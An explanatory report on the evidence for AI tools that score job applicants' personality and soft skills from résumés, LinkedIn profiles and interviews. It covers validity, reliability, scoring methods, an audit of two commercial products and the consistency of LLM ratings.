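# Do AI personality and soft-skill scores predict job performance? The evidence and its gaps

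## What the scores are and what "valid" means

Some employers use software that estimates an applicant's personality or soft skills from existing material, such as a résumé, a LinkedIn profile, social media posts or a recorded interview. The applicant doesn't fill in a personality questionnaire. An algorithm turns the material into scores, which a recruiter uses to help decide who gets to the next round.

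Suppose software processes the LinkedIn profile of an applicant for a job as an insurance claims handler and returns "conscientiousness 72". For the employer to rely on that number, the profile has to carry some information about how conscientious the applicant is, and the software has to extract it consistently. The score has to reflect conscientiousness rather than, say, fluent writing or a long employment history, and conscientious people have to be better than others at handling claims. Alternatively, the employer could have direct evidence that high scorers turned out to do the job better, whatever the score measures. The employer also has to know what scale the score uses. It could mean 72 points out of 100, or it could mean that the applicant scored above 72% of some comparison group, in which case the employer has to know which group.

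### Traits, soft skills and the tools on sale

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly, dependable and persistent, is one of the five traits in the Big Five, the standard model of personality. The others are openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (cooperation and consideration for others) and emotional stability (calm under pressure). Psychologists usually measure these traits with questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements such as "I pay attention to details" describe them. The rise of the Big Five in the 1990s made industrial-organizational psychologists, who study behaviour at work, more willing to accept personality tests in hiring, though they still disagree about the practice (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022).

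The term "soft skills" is less settled. It covers work behaviours such as communication, teamwork and adaptability, which employers often call competencies. A trait is a general tendency, whereas a soft skill is something a person does more or less well and can improve with practice. A quiet person, for example, may have learned to run an excellent meeting. A researcher can check an extraversion score against a well-studied questionnaire, but adaptability has no agreed measure, and two vendors may use the word for different things. Some products score both traits and soft skills. One is Talent Select AI, which SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, describes as an interview-scoring product. The product's website lists the Big Five, eight competencies and four motivational traits: grit, enthusiasm, proactiveness and empathy.

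The tools differ mainly in the data they use. Humantic AI and Crystal, the two products that Rhea and colleagues audited, score personality traits numerically from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI names Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal claims that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use it, but neither vendor separates hiring from other uses such as sales. Manatal, a system for managing job applications, builds profiles of applicants from public social media data, according to *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International.

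Automated video interview software analyses what applicants say, how they say it (pitch, loudness) and how they act on camera. In an experiment by Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022), summarised by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), such models gave higher extraversion scores to people who spoke louder and faster and smiled more. They gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who used longer words and fewer filler replies like "OK". Other tools score applicants' typed answers to a chatbot or their behaviour in a short computer game.

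Employers use most of these. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, collected evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Recruitment Rewired*). The ICO's *Key findings* describe employers who score CVs, behaviour games and written interview answers, and some who evaluate the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict personality types. The ICO saw no employer using AI on biometric data, for example to detect emotions. Employers tended to apply the tools early, before any direct human contact. One company gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take an assessment of the personality traits it wants. With so many applicants per place, a score at that stage can rule out most of them before a person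 has looked at their applications.

It is uncertain how common this is. In December 2025, SHRM surveyed HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting and 39% said it used AI somewhere in HR. The HR figure was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. These percentages are approximate because SHRM drew respondents from its own panel, did not weight the data, and gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Tools that score traits or soft skills can account for only part of the 27%, because AI is also commonly used to extract data from résumés, schedule interviews and place job advertisements. In Britain, the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* from CIPD, the professional body for HR, describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited".

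Privacy International repeats a much higher estimate, which it links to the World Economic Forum, that 90% of employers use some automated or algorithmic system to prioritise, rank or deselect candidates. That would include a form that rejects anyone who ticks "no" to having the right to work in the country, so the estimate doesn't show how many employers score personality.

### Correlation and reliability

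Most of the evidence on these tools comes as correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. To compute it, a researcher converts each person's two measures to distances from their averages, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), multiplies each person's two distances, and averages the products. If claims handlers with above-average scores tend to close an above-average number of claims, the products are mostly positive, and r is positive too.

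Correlations in hiring research are rarely large. To see what a small one means in practice, suppose that scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and an employer hires only from the top half of the scores. At r = 0, half of those hired will be above-average performers, the same as with no score. At r = 0.2 the share is 56%, and at r = 0.5 it is 67%. A score with an r of 0.2 can be useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is a weak guide to how any single applicant will perform.

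Reliability is how consistent a score is when the same person is measured again or in an equivalent way. If the claims applicant gets 72 on Monday and 55 on Thursday from an unchanged profile, the reliability is poor. Rhea and colleagues say it can be tested across time, across equivalent forms of a test, and across settings. The underlying theory treats each observed score as a true score plus error, so reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

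How reliable a score needs to be depends on its use. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein, who accept a reliability of 0.80 for comparing groups but set 0.90 as the "bare minimum" for making decisions about individuals, and prefer 0.95. The typical error in a score equals the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability. If conscientiousness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a reliability of 0.80 means that a reported score is within about 9 points of the person's true score nineteen times in twenty. The applicant with 72 may well have a lower true score than a rival with 65. At a reliability of 0.95, the margin falls to about 4 points.

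Poor reliability also limits what a score can predict, because random error doesn't correlate with any outcome. In the same theory, a score's correlation with an outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so the maximum is about 0.71 when reliability is 0.50. But a reliable score doesn't necessarily measure the trait it is named after. A program that counted the words in each profile and labelled the total "conscientiousness" would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same result every time, but it wouldn't measure conscientiousness.

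### Four kinds of validity

Rhea and colleagues define validity as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. In hiring, people also use the word for whether a score predicts an outcome the employer cares about. These are separate properties that need separate evidence, so the claim "our tool is validated" means almost nothing unless someone specifies what the tool was validated against.

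Convergent validity is how well a score agrees with another measure of the same trait. An AI conscientiousness score has it if applicants who score high also score high on an established questionnaire, or if people who know them well describe them as dependable. The result depends on the comparison measure, since a score may agree with applicants' views of themselves but not with interviewers' views of them, or the reverse.

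Discriminant validity is how well scores for different traits stay distinct. Suppose the software's conscientiousness and extraversion scores correlate at 0.9 across a few thousand profiles. Plenty of sociable people are disorganised, so the software is probably measuring one thing, perhaps how polished the profile is, and reporting it under two names. A tool can have some convergent validity and still lack discriminant validity, because polish might correlate a little with every desirable trait.

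Criterion-related validity is how well a score correlates with the outcome it is used to predict, known as the criterion. The insurance company could test it by recording each applicant's score, hiring without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. Researchers call this a predictive study. A concurrent study is quicker because researchers score current employees and measure their performance at about the same time. Its weakness is that current employees differ from applicants, since they have already been selected once and have less reason to polish their profiles. Both designs have performance data only for people who got the job, which usually lowers the observed correlation.

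Incremental validity is what a score adds to prediction beyond the measures an employer already has. Suppose the insurer already uses a personality questionnaire that correlates 0.25 with performance, and a vendor offers an AI score that correlates 0.20. If the two measures are unrelated, the best combination of them correlates about 0.32 with performance. If they correlate 0.7 with each other, as two measures of the same trait might, the combination correlates only about 0.25. The AI score would then add almost nothing to prediction, despite having criterion-related validity of its own, although it might still be cheaper or faster than the questionnaire.

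### What counts as job performance

"Job performance" sounds like a single quantity. In practice researchers pick something they can record, and the choice affects the answer.

The most common measure of job performance is a supervisor's rating, because nearly every job has a supervisor and few jobs have output that can be counted. Ratings can reflect quality, judgement and difficulty, which raw counts miss. But they also reflect how much the supervisor likes the employee, and two supervisors who rate the same person often disagree. If the supervisor has seen the AI score, it may influence the rating, in which case the study is partly comparing the score with itself.

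Output measures, such as claims closed per week, sales and error rates, avoid some of this. But output also depends on circumstances. A claims handler who gets the complicated cases will close fewer claims, and a salesperson in a rich district will sell more.

Performance also includes conduct outside the core tasks. Psychologists distinguish helpful conduct, such as covering for a sick colleague or training a newcomer, from harmful conduct, such as theft, bullying or unexplained absence. Personality may matter more for this conduct than for technical tasks, which depend heavily on knowledge and ability. A score might therefore predict who breaks the rules without predicting who processes claims accurately.

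Turnover, meaning who leaves and when, is easy to record and expensive for employers. Performance is one of its many causes, since weak employees get dismissed and strong ones get better offers. A tool that lowers turnover may be worth paying for, but lower turnover alone does not show that the people who stay are good at the work.

Studies and marketing also use other outcomes as stand-ins for performance, and these are further removed from it. Recruiters decide who is hired, so a score that predicts hiring reflects what recruiters like, which may be what the employer bought the tool to avoid. An interview rating is an opinion formed before the applicant has done any of the work. Pay depends on occupation, seniority, location and bargaining as well as merit, so a score could correlate with income across a large sample simply because it separates lawyers from shop assistants. That correlation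 would not help an employer choose between two applicants for the same job.

Evidence about other outcomes is easily mistaken for evidence about job performance. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment brought them candidates who "performed better during the final stages of recruitment", and that retention improved. Doing well in the final stages is success at being selected. Retention is an outcome on the job, but the ICO gives no figures for it. In the experiment by Hickman and colleagues, students' video-interview scores correlated with school grades and admission-test results. The scores also often improved predictions of academic outcomes beyond what self-ratings and interviewers' ratings could predict (incremental validity). As SIOP points out, the experiment did not examine job performance.

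Many employers don't collect the missing evidence themselves. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said their organisation does not formally measure the success of its AI investments.

### From data to score to trait to performance

Rhea and colleagues say that any personality test used in hiring assumes that the traits are meaningful, that the test measures them, and that the results predict how employees perform. They apply the same three assumptions to algorithmic tests. For scores from online data, it is useful to treat the case for the score as a chain of claims that begins one step earlier, with the data itself.

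- From data to score: the profile contains relevant information, and the software turns it into a number that stays stable when nothing relevant has changed.
- From score to trait: the number measures the trait or skill that its label names.
- From trait to performance: people with more of that trait or skill do this job better.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. Rhea and colleagues mention a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, one of their co-authors, of software that scored applicants' English over the phone. It produced "English competency" scores even when the speaker used only German or Chinese. English may well matter in the jobs concerned, but these scores were not evidence of the speaker's English skill.

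An AI score can also be a very weak predictor of performance even when each step is moderately successful. Suppose the score correlates 0.4 with real conscientiousness, and conscientiousness correlates 0.2 with performance. If the score relates to performance only through the trait, its correlation with performance is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. In the earlier example of hiring from the top half, 52 or 53 of every hundred hires would be above-average performers, instead of 50.

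That calculation makes a large assumption, because a score made from a LinkedIn profile may pick up many things besides conscientiousness, and some of them could help or hurt at work. If a score has a correlation of 0.4 with a trait, and the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with performance, the correlation between score and performance could mathematically be anywhere from about −0.82 to 0.98. The extremes are unrealistic, but the correlation could still be positive or negative. Evidence that a score measures a trait, together with evidence that the trait predicts performance, makes it plausible that the score predicts performance but doesn't prove it.

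An employer can test whether a score predicts performance without knowing what the score measures. If the insurer scores its applicants, hires without using the scores, and finds a year later that high scorers handle claims better, it has evidence for using the score in that job. The score could reflect careful spelling, which might be what a claims handler needs. On the narrow question of whether the score predicts performance, a good study of this kind is stronger evidence than any argument about traits.

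But the shortcut doesn't show why a score works, so an employer can't tell whether it will work for a different job or keep working once applicants start writing their profiles with an AI system. The employer also can't tell whether the score is a proxy for something like age or native language, which is a legal matter as well as a scientific one. A score can predict claims handling without measuring conscientiousness, so the employer has no grounds to describe a rejected applicant as lacking it. A null result is hard to interpret for the same reason. The score may have been noise, or it may have measured conscientiousness well in a job where conscientiousness makes little difference. Only separate evidence on the middle steps can distinguish the two.

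## How online data become a personality or soft-skill score

Software can turn the claims applicant's LinkedIn profile into "conscientiousness 72" in two main ways. In the older method, supervised learning, developers collect material from many people whose conscientiousness they have already measured, and a program finds which features of the material go with high scores. In the newer method, developers give the profile to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text, and ask it for a rating.

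### Learning from people with known scores

The supervised method needs some online data from each person and a score that the developers treat as the true one, called the label. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) used data from people who had answered a Big Five questionnaire of 20 to 100 questions on a Facebook app called myPersonality and given the app access to their status updates. The researchers kept the roughly 71,500 people who had written at least 1,000 words. *Machine learning in recruiting* (Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and short written answers from 8,313 applicants on an Australian platform that places students in part-time jobs. Their labels came from a 20-question personality test they had filled in when they signed up.

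Developers next turn the text, such as a CV, into numbers that an algorithm can process, called features. The simplest features are counts. Park and colleagues counted words, emoticons and short phrases such as "happy birthday", then divided by each person's total so that nobody scored higher for writing more. They also used software to find 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur together, such as "human", "spiritual", "compassion" and "universe". This produced 51,060 features per person, which they cut to 5,106 for each trait by dropping features unrelated to the trait and condensing the rest.

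Embeddings capture similarities between words that word counts miss, such as that between "organised" and "methodical". An embedding is a list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that usually surround it in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar lists. Grunenberg and colleagues took a ready-made list of 300 numbers for each word and averaged the lists over the whole document. Together with word counts, topics, standard word categories and text length, this gave 694 features. Averaging discards word order, so "the client thanked the manager" and "the manager thanked the client" have identical averages. Newer embeddings, which language models compute from whole passages, reflect word order.

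The program then gives every feature a weight. A person's predicted score is a baseline plus the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Ordinary regression picks the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible, which works badly with thousands of features because some will fit by coincidence. If three very conscientious people in the sample happen to mention sailing, "sailing" may get a large weight. Park and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

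Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here yᵢ is person i's label, xᵢⱼ is that person's value on feature j, bⱼ is the weight of feature j, and b₀ is the baseline. The expression before the plus sign is the total squared error. The expression after it is the penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number λ that the developer sets. A weight stays large only if that reduces the total squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. The weight of "sailing", which helps with three people, ends up near zero, while a pattern that holds across hundreds of people keeps most of its weight.

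With λ at zero this is ordinary regression, and a larger λ pulls all the weights closer to zero. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that predicts best for people whose data they did not use to fit the weights. They normally do not penalise the baseline, as Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*. The method deliberately makes the weights too small so that they are more stable. Hastie describes the unpenalised weights in a simulation with 100 data points and 54 features as "wild but unbiased"; the ridge weights came much closer to the true ones.

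Like ridge, the lasso penalises large weights, but it uses their absolute size and sets some weights to exactly zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties. Grunenberg and colleagues mainly used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but a simple lasso did almost as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 400 LinkedIn profiles whose owners averaged 3.60 on a conscientiousness questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The developer measures three features of each profile: how often it uses planning words such as "deadline", the share of past jobs with full dates and descriptions, and the number of exclamation marks. The developer expresses each feature in standard deviations from its average. To keep the arithmetic simple, the features in this example are unrelated to each other.

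Say ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25, 0.125 and −0.125. With λ at 100, ridge regression multiplies each weight by 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, which leaves 0.20, 0.10 and −0.10. The claims applicant is 0.5 standard deviations above average on planning words, 1.0 above on complete job entries and 0.6 above on exclamation marks. The predicted score is

3.60 + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 1.0) − (0.10 × 0.6) = 3.74

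If the predictions follow a bell curve, 3.74 is higher than about 72% of them, so the tool reports "72". The model predicted only that the applicant would score 0.14 of a point above average on a five-point questionnaire, but a recruiter who sees "72" might picture someone unusually conscientious. Predictions from weak features bunch together near the average, so converting them to percentiles makes small differences look large. If real questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlate 0.35 with the predictions, about a third of the people with a prediction of 3.74 would score below 3.1 or above 4.4.

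### Testing on people held out

A model with enough features can fit even random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the people in its training data is very weak evidence that it works for others. Park and colleagues therefore fitted their model on 66,732 users and tested it on the other 4,824. Grunenberg and colleagues, who had fewer people, used cross-validation. They divided the applicants into ten groups, fitted the model on nine, predicted scores for the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. They chose the model's settings by further splitting each set of nine groups.

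Overlap between training and test data can easily spoil such a test. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 218 studies that built personality-prediction models and found only 44 that explicitly separated fitting, tuning and final testing. They also describe a widely used collection of short YouTube clips with personality ratings. More than 80% of its validation and test clips come from a video that also supplied training clips, so a model could do well on them by matching the speaker and the room.

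Even a clean test covers only people and material like those in the sample. The Facebook users in the study by Park and colleagues were 23 years old on average and were writing to their friends. The phrase "happy birthday" is unlikely to indicate the same thing in a claims handler's LinkedIn summary as it does in those posts. According to Novikov and colleagues, text-based models do substantially worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on, though usually still better than chance.

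### Asking a language model for a rating

The LLM method uses no labelled cases, hand-built features or fitting. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users, in batches of 20. The prompt began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" and asked only for numbers from 1 to 5. They averaged the ratings across batches and three repeat runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old now, but the procedure has hardly changed. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, gave a similar prompt to five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked for "high" or "low" on each trait.

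Developers who prompt an LLM for a score don't have to persuade thousands of people to fill in a questionnaire, and they can score a different trait, such as adaptability, by changing a word in the prompt. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes this kind of prompting as a common way to use LLMs where labelled data are scarce.

An LLM prompted for a score returns a plausible number on the first try, whether or not the number is accurate. A developer who uses the supervised method has to collect labels, and can then run a held-out test with little extra work. LLM scores can be tested the same way. Peters and Matz did this and found that the scores agreed with self-reports slightly less than those of purpose-trained models did. But an LLM product can produce scores without this test, so a vendor in a hurry can skip it.

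A supervised model also learns the average score from its labels, whereas an LLM's "4 out of 5" isn't based on a comparison group. In the Facebook data, both GPT models rated people lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people had rated themselves. In related work on using LLMs to predict survey answers, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) treats ridge regression as a reference rather than an equal competitor, because the regression learns from other people's answers to the same question and the LLM doesn't get them.

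It is also hard to find out what an LLM's rating is based on. A fitted model at least has fixed weights, although Park and colleagues concede that condensing the features turned theirs into something of a "black box". Providers of commercial LLMs keep the internals private and often revise the models. Harbison and Goel therefore tested LLMs by removing words about topics and demographics from the texts, keeping function words and emotional vocabulary, and checking whether the ratings still matched the questionnaire labels. Some matches weakened, which suggests that the ratings had depended partly on what people wrote about. Single Facebook statuses, which averaged about 17 words, provided little stable evidence of any trait, but the models still assigned labels to them.

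An LLM's explanation of a personality label is also generated text, and may not describe how the model produced the label. When Harbison and Goel instructed GPT-4o-mini to justify its extraversion labels by writing style, its explanations focused more on style but still cited topical content.

Developers can also combine the methods by using a language model's embeddings as the features in a regression. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) tried both this approach and direct prompting. Unlike direct prompting, the combined approach requires labeled data and a held-out test.

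### Cues and the lens model

Neither method can use information that isn't in the profile. Psychologists describe this limit with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. An observer can't see a trait directly and has to judge it from visible signs, called cues. The judgement will be accurate only if some cues are related to the trait and the observer uses those cues consistently.

*LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen* (Härtel, Schuler and Back, 2024) applied the model to 406 LinkedIn users. The users filled in a narcissism questionnaire and took intelligence tests, while three trained coders recorded 64 cues from their profiles. Some cues were counts, such as the number of listed skills, and others needed judgement, such as whether the person was smiling (Dolan, 2024, *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles*). Users who scored higher on narcissism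 tended to have a background picture, list public speaking as a skill and smile less. Those with higher intelligence scores tended to list honours and awards, describe their jobs and education in detail, and name schools with many followers. An elastic net fitted to the cues predicted both traits moderately well. *Relationships between resumé cues and applicants' personality* (Härtel, Breil and colleagues) examined 70 similar cues in résumés, including an appealing look and creative hobbies.

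If a single cue is the only link between the ratings and the trait, the correlation between ratings and trait is the correlation between ratings and cue multiplied by the correlation between cue and trait. The same rule applied to the chain from score to trait to performance. For example, a scorer who judges carefulness by the detail in job descriptions can't distinguish careful people from careless ones if both write equally detailed descriptions.

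Cues to personality can disappear when everyone has the same reason to behave well. Grunenberg and colleagues suggest this is one reason recruiters struggle to judge conscientiousness from applications. Careless people leave spelling mistakes in their social media posts, but nearly everyone checks a CV, so mistakes there don't help recruiters identify careless applicants. Interviewers can try to draw out a trait with specific questions, whereas the owner of a LinkedIn profile decides what it contains. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked people in mock video interviews to think of times when their workspace was disorganised and to say how typical that was of them.

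A scorer can also misuse cues that are present. Härtel later had Microsoft Copilot, an assistant running on GPT-4, rate 406 LinkedIn profiles, and compared its ratings with 32 coded cues. The ratings followed some valid cues, but they were also biased towards the positive and showed "cue overgeneralization", in which a cue that is informative about one trait also shifts the scores for others.

Hand-coding is too slow for a commercial tool, so Tavoosi wrote software to code the profiles of 960 employees (*Predicting Personality from LinkedIn Profiles Using Natural Language Processing*, 2024). Models that included the profile's text could predict all the Big Five traits, but models that used only the other features generally could not. This seems to be a reason to prefer text to pictures and counts, at least for the Big Five.

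Any of these cues can stop being informative. A background picture is informative only while some kinds of people are more likely than others to add one. If career advisers start recommending background pictures to everybody, a fitted model will keep giving higher narcissism scores to people who add them until someone retrains it.

### The choice of label

The developer chooses what y is in the ridge formula. A model fitted to self-reports predicts how people describe themselves, while one fitted to recruiters' ratings of the same profiles predicts recruiters' impressions, and either score can be sold as "conscientiousness". Suppose the claims applicant is modest and scores 3.2 on the questionnaire, but a recruiter who admires the neat profile gives a 4.5. The first model would link a profile like this to below-average conscientiousness and the second to above-average.

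According to Novikov and colleagues, strangers agree with each other about someone's personality much more than they agree with the person's own account, so predicting strangers' ratings is a legitimate problem but a different one from predicting self-reports. The researchers also find that models tend to predict strangers' ratings more accurately. This is expected, because the strangers and the model work from the same clip or profile, while people rating themselves draw on their whole lives. Buyers should therefore be careful with a high accuracy figure, which may only mean that the vendor chose to predict strangers' ratings.

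People may flatter themselves in self-reports. The Australian students answered their questionnaire on a platform that would show their profiles to employers, and some may have presented themselves as tidier and calmer than they are. A model trained on such answers partly predicts who describes themselves favourably. A model trained on recruiters' ratings may copy the recruiters' prejudices. If recruiters assume that graduates of a certain university are conscientious, the model gives the university's name a positive weight and applies that assumption to every applicant.

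Better raters help to some extent. Zhang and colleagues criticise older video collections because their ratings came from untrained crowd workers and mainly reflect first impressions. They used trained raters and scales that describe behaviour, and also collected a 100-question self-report from the people being rated. For video interviews, SIOP's research brief on the experiment by Hickman and colleagues reports some support for models trained on observers' ratings rather than self-reports, but advises caution. Even trained raters, however, are judging people in an interview, not at work.

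A developer who wants to predict job performance can use a measure of it as the label, such as a supervisor's rating after a year or claims closed per week, without estimating any trait. Aguado, Andrés and colleagues (2019), in *LinkedIn “Big Four”*, related features of technology workers' LinkedIn profiles directly to productivity and absenteeism, but they did not train a scoring model on those outcomes.

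Training a model on job performance targets the right outcome, but performance labels are scarce. Park and colleagues trained their model on 66,732 people. An insurer that hires 200 claims handlers a year gets only 200 labels a year, all for people it chose to hire. With so few labels, the model's weights will either mostly reflect coincidence or shrink almost to zero. The model also learns any favouritism or luck with cases that affected the labels.

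Turnover data are easier to collect, but a model trained on them predicts who will stay, whatever the reason. It might give lower scores to applicants who live far from the office or whose skills attract offers from other firms, and the second group could be the best claims handlers in the pool. If an employer buys a model trained on another company's staff, the scores will also reflect that company's supervisors, commutes and local job market.

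## Whether the same person gets the same score

Whatever label a developer chooses, part of each score is random error, which lowers the score's correlation with performance. Psychologists call this loss attenuation, and calculate it as

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

The true r is the correlation researchers would find if neither measure contained random error. Random errors in the scores make the scores more spread out but don't change how much scores and performance vary together. A correlation divides this shared variation by the spread of each measure, so the extra spread makes the correlation smaller. Random errors in the performance measure have the same effect.

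Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, the score has a reliability of 0.31 and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60. A study would then find a correlation of about 0.13, which is 0.30 × √(0.31 × 0.60). If the score's reliability were 0.95, the study would find about 0.23. The 0.31 comes from a test of an LLM on LinkedIn profiles, and the other figures are for illustration.

Errors in supervisors' ratings only make a score look like a worse predictor, because the employer cares about the work itself, not the ratings. But the employer has to choose between applicants using the score, so errors in the score do make it a worse predictor. If the ratings had no errors, the score in this example would correlate 0.30 × √0.31, or about 0.17, with performance. Hiring from the top half of the scores would then give 55 above-average performers in every hundred hires, compared with 60 if the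 score had no random error.

Whether a difference in scores counts as error depends on how employers use the scores. If a recruiter compares one applicant's résumé score with another's LinkedIn score, any difference caused by the type of document is error, even if the software always gives the same document the same score.

### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Humantic AI and Crystal both let recruiters make that comparison. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality*, bought subscriptions to both products and scored material from 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University. The students supplied 92 LinkedIn profiles, 89 résumés and 32 Twitter accounts. Both products score dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of a commercial personality model called DiSC. Humantic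 AI calls conscientiousness "calculativeness" and also scores the Big Five.

The researchers obtained two scores for each student, changing only one thing between the first and second where they could, and correlated the two sets. They used rank correlations, which depend on the order of the students, not the size of the gaps between their scores. They judged the results against Nunnally and Bernstein's minimum of 0.90 and preferred level of 0.95. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across traits.

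| What differed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, scored back to back | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| Nothing, scored 31 days apart | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |

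Crystal gave an unchanged résumé the same scores a month later. But the consistency of its dominance and influence scores between PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumés fell below the 0.90 minimum. Two students' steadiness scores rose from around 30 with plain text to around 60 with a PDF, and two others' fell by about as much. Nobody in the sample got a steadiness score between 40 and 50, so a trivial change in the input could apparently move a person from one cluster of scores to another.

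Humantic AI's scores were consistent across file formats, but not between résumés with and without a LinkedIn address. When the address was included, the results contained photos and job details that appeared only on LinkedIn, so the software seems to have fetched the profile and used it in place of the résumé. It also stored a link between the profile and any email address in the same document. When the researchers later submitted a page that was blank except for that email address, they got the same personality scores. In one case the software linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a referee named on the student's résumé. If the referee had applied for a job through Humantic AI, the software would presumably have returned the student's scores.

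A software update is unlikely to explain the low correlations between scores for résumés with and without the LinkedIn address. Humantic AI scored the two versions about two weeks apart in spring 2021, and over the same period its scores for unchanged résumés correlated at 0.96 or higher.

The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles matters most to an employer who scores online data. Crystal scored both documents on the same day, so neither an update nor a change in the student can explain correlations of 0.23 to 0.53. Humantic AI scored them months apart, which makes its figures harder to interpret. But for 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, and whose documents it scored in the same period, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. The two scores should agree even though the documents differ, because these products claim to score the person rather than the document,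 and they let recruiters rank people from different sources in one list.

Scores from LinkedIn profiles also changed a lot over seven to ten months. Students add jobs and rewrite their summaries as they finish their degrees, so some of the change reflects new material in the profiles. Even so, an employer trying to measure a lasting trait has a problem if the score depends on when the applicant last edited the profile.

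Rhea and colleagues marked Humantic AI as unstable over 31 days because of a statistically significant change in openness, but the median moved only from 6.15 to 6.13 on a ten-point scale, which is too small to matter. The sample may also have lowered the correlations. Students in similar fields at one university probably differ less from one another than people in general do, and the same amount of error produces a lower correlation in a group of similar people. But applicants for a single job tend to be similar too, so the sample isn't a bad stand-in for a real applicant pool.

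The researchers ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021, so the results describe software that is now more than five years old. A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed it and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, so they gave up possible access to the models and data.

### Repeated ratings from language models

An LLM can give the same document different scores. It normally generates text by drawing each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt and profile can produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. When Härtel had Microsoft Copilot rate the 406 LinkedIn profiles twice, the correlations between the two runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, with higher correlations for traits that are easier to observe. Even the highest is below the 0.90 minimum, and at 0.31, more than two-thirds of the variation in scores is random.

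Peters and Matz found high agreement between their three rounds of ratings of Facebook users. The agreement was probably higher because they averaged over batches of updates before comparing the rounds, which cancelled out much of the randomness.

The gain from averaging follows a simple formula. If one run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single run has a reliability of 0.31, averaging three runs raises it to 0.57, ten to 0.82 and twenty to 0.90. With ten runs, the observed correlation with performance in the earlier example would rise from 0.13 to 0.21. A vendor can average more runs without collecting new data.

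In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro repeatedly rate the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of their posts. Gemini's ratings varied less between runs, but averaging the repeated ratings gave both models what the researchers call excellent reliability. Compared with the users' own questionnaires, the averaged ratings were still systematically too low on agreeableness and conscientiousness and too high on extraversion.

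Averaging can't remove errors that are the same in every run. Suppose the claims applicant's conscientiousness is 3.2 on a five-point scale, but the LLM rates well-written profiles like this one half a point too high. Five runs might return 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.6. Over hundreds of runs, the random errors would cancel out and the average would settle near 3.7, still half a point too high.

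In this example, the LLM adds half a point only to people whose profiles are well written, so averaging its ratings produces a very consistent ranking that partly reflects writing quality. If it added half a point to everybody, the order of the applicants and the correlation with performance would stay the same. The true r in the attenuation formula is the correlation between performance and the LLM's long-run average rating, and consistent ratings don't guarantee that this correlation is above zero.

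Developers can also reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At the lowest setting, the software usually gives the same answer each time, but that answer is no more accurate. Crystal's software gave identical scores on repeated runs, yet its scores changed when the same résumé was submitted as a PDF instead of plain text.

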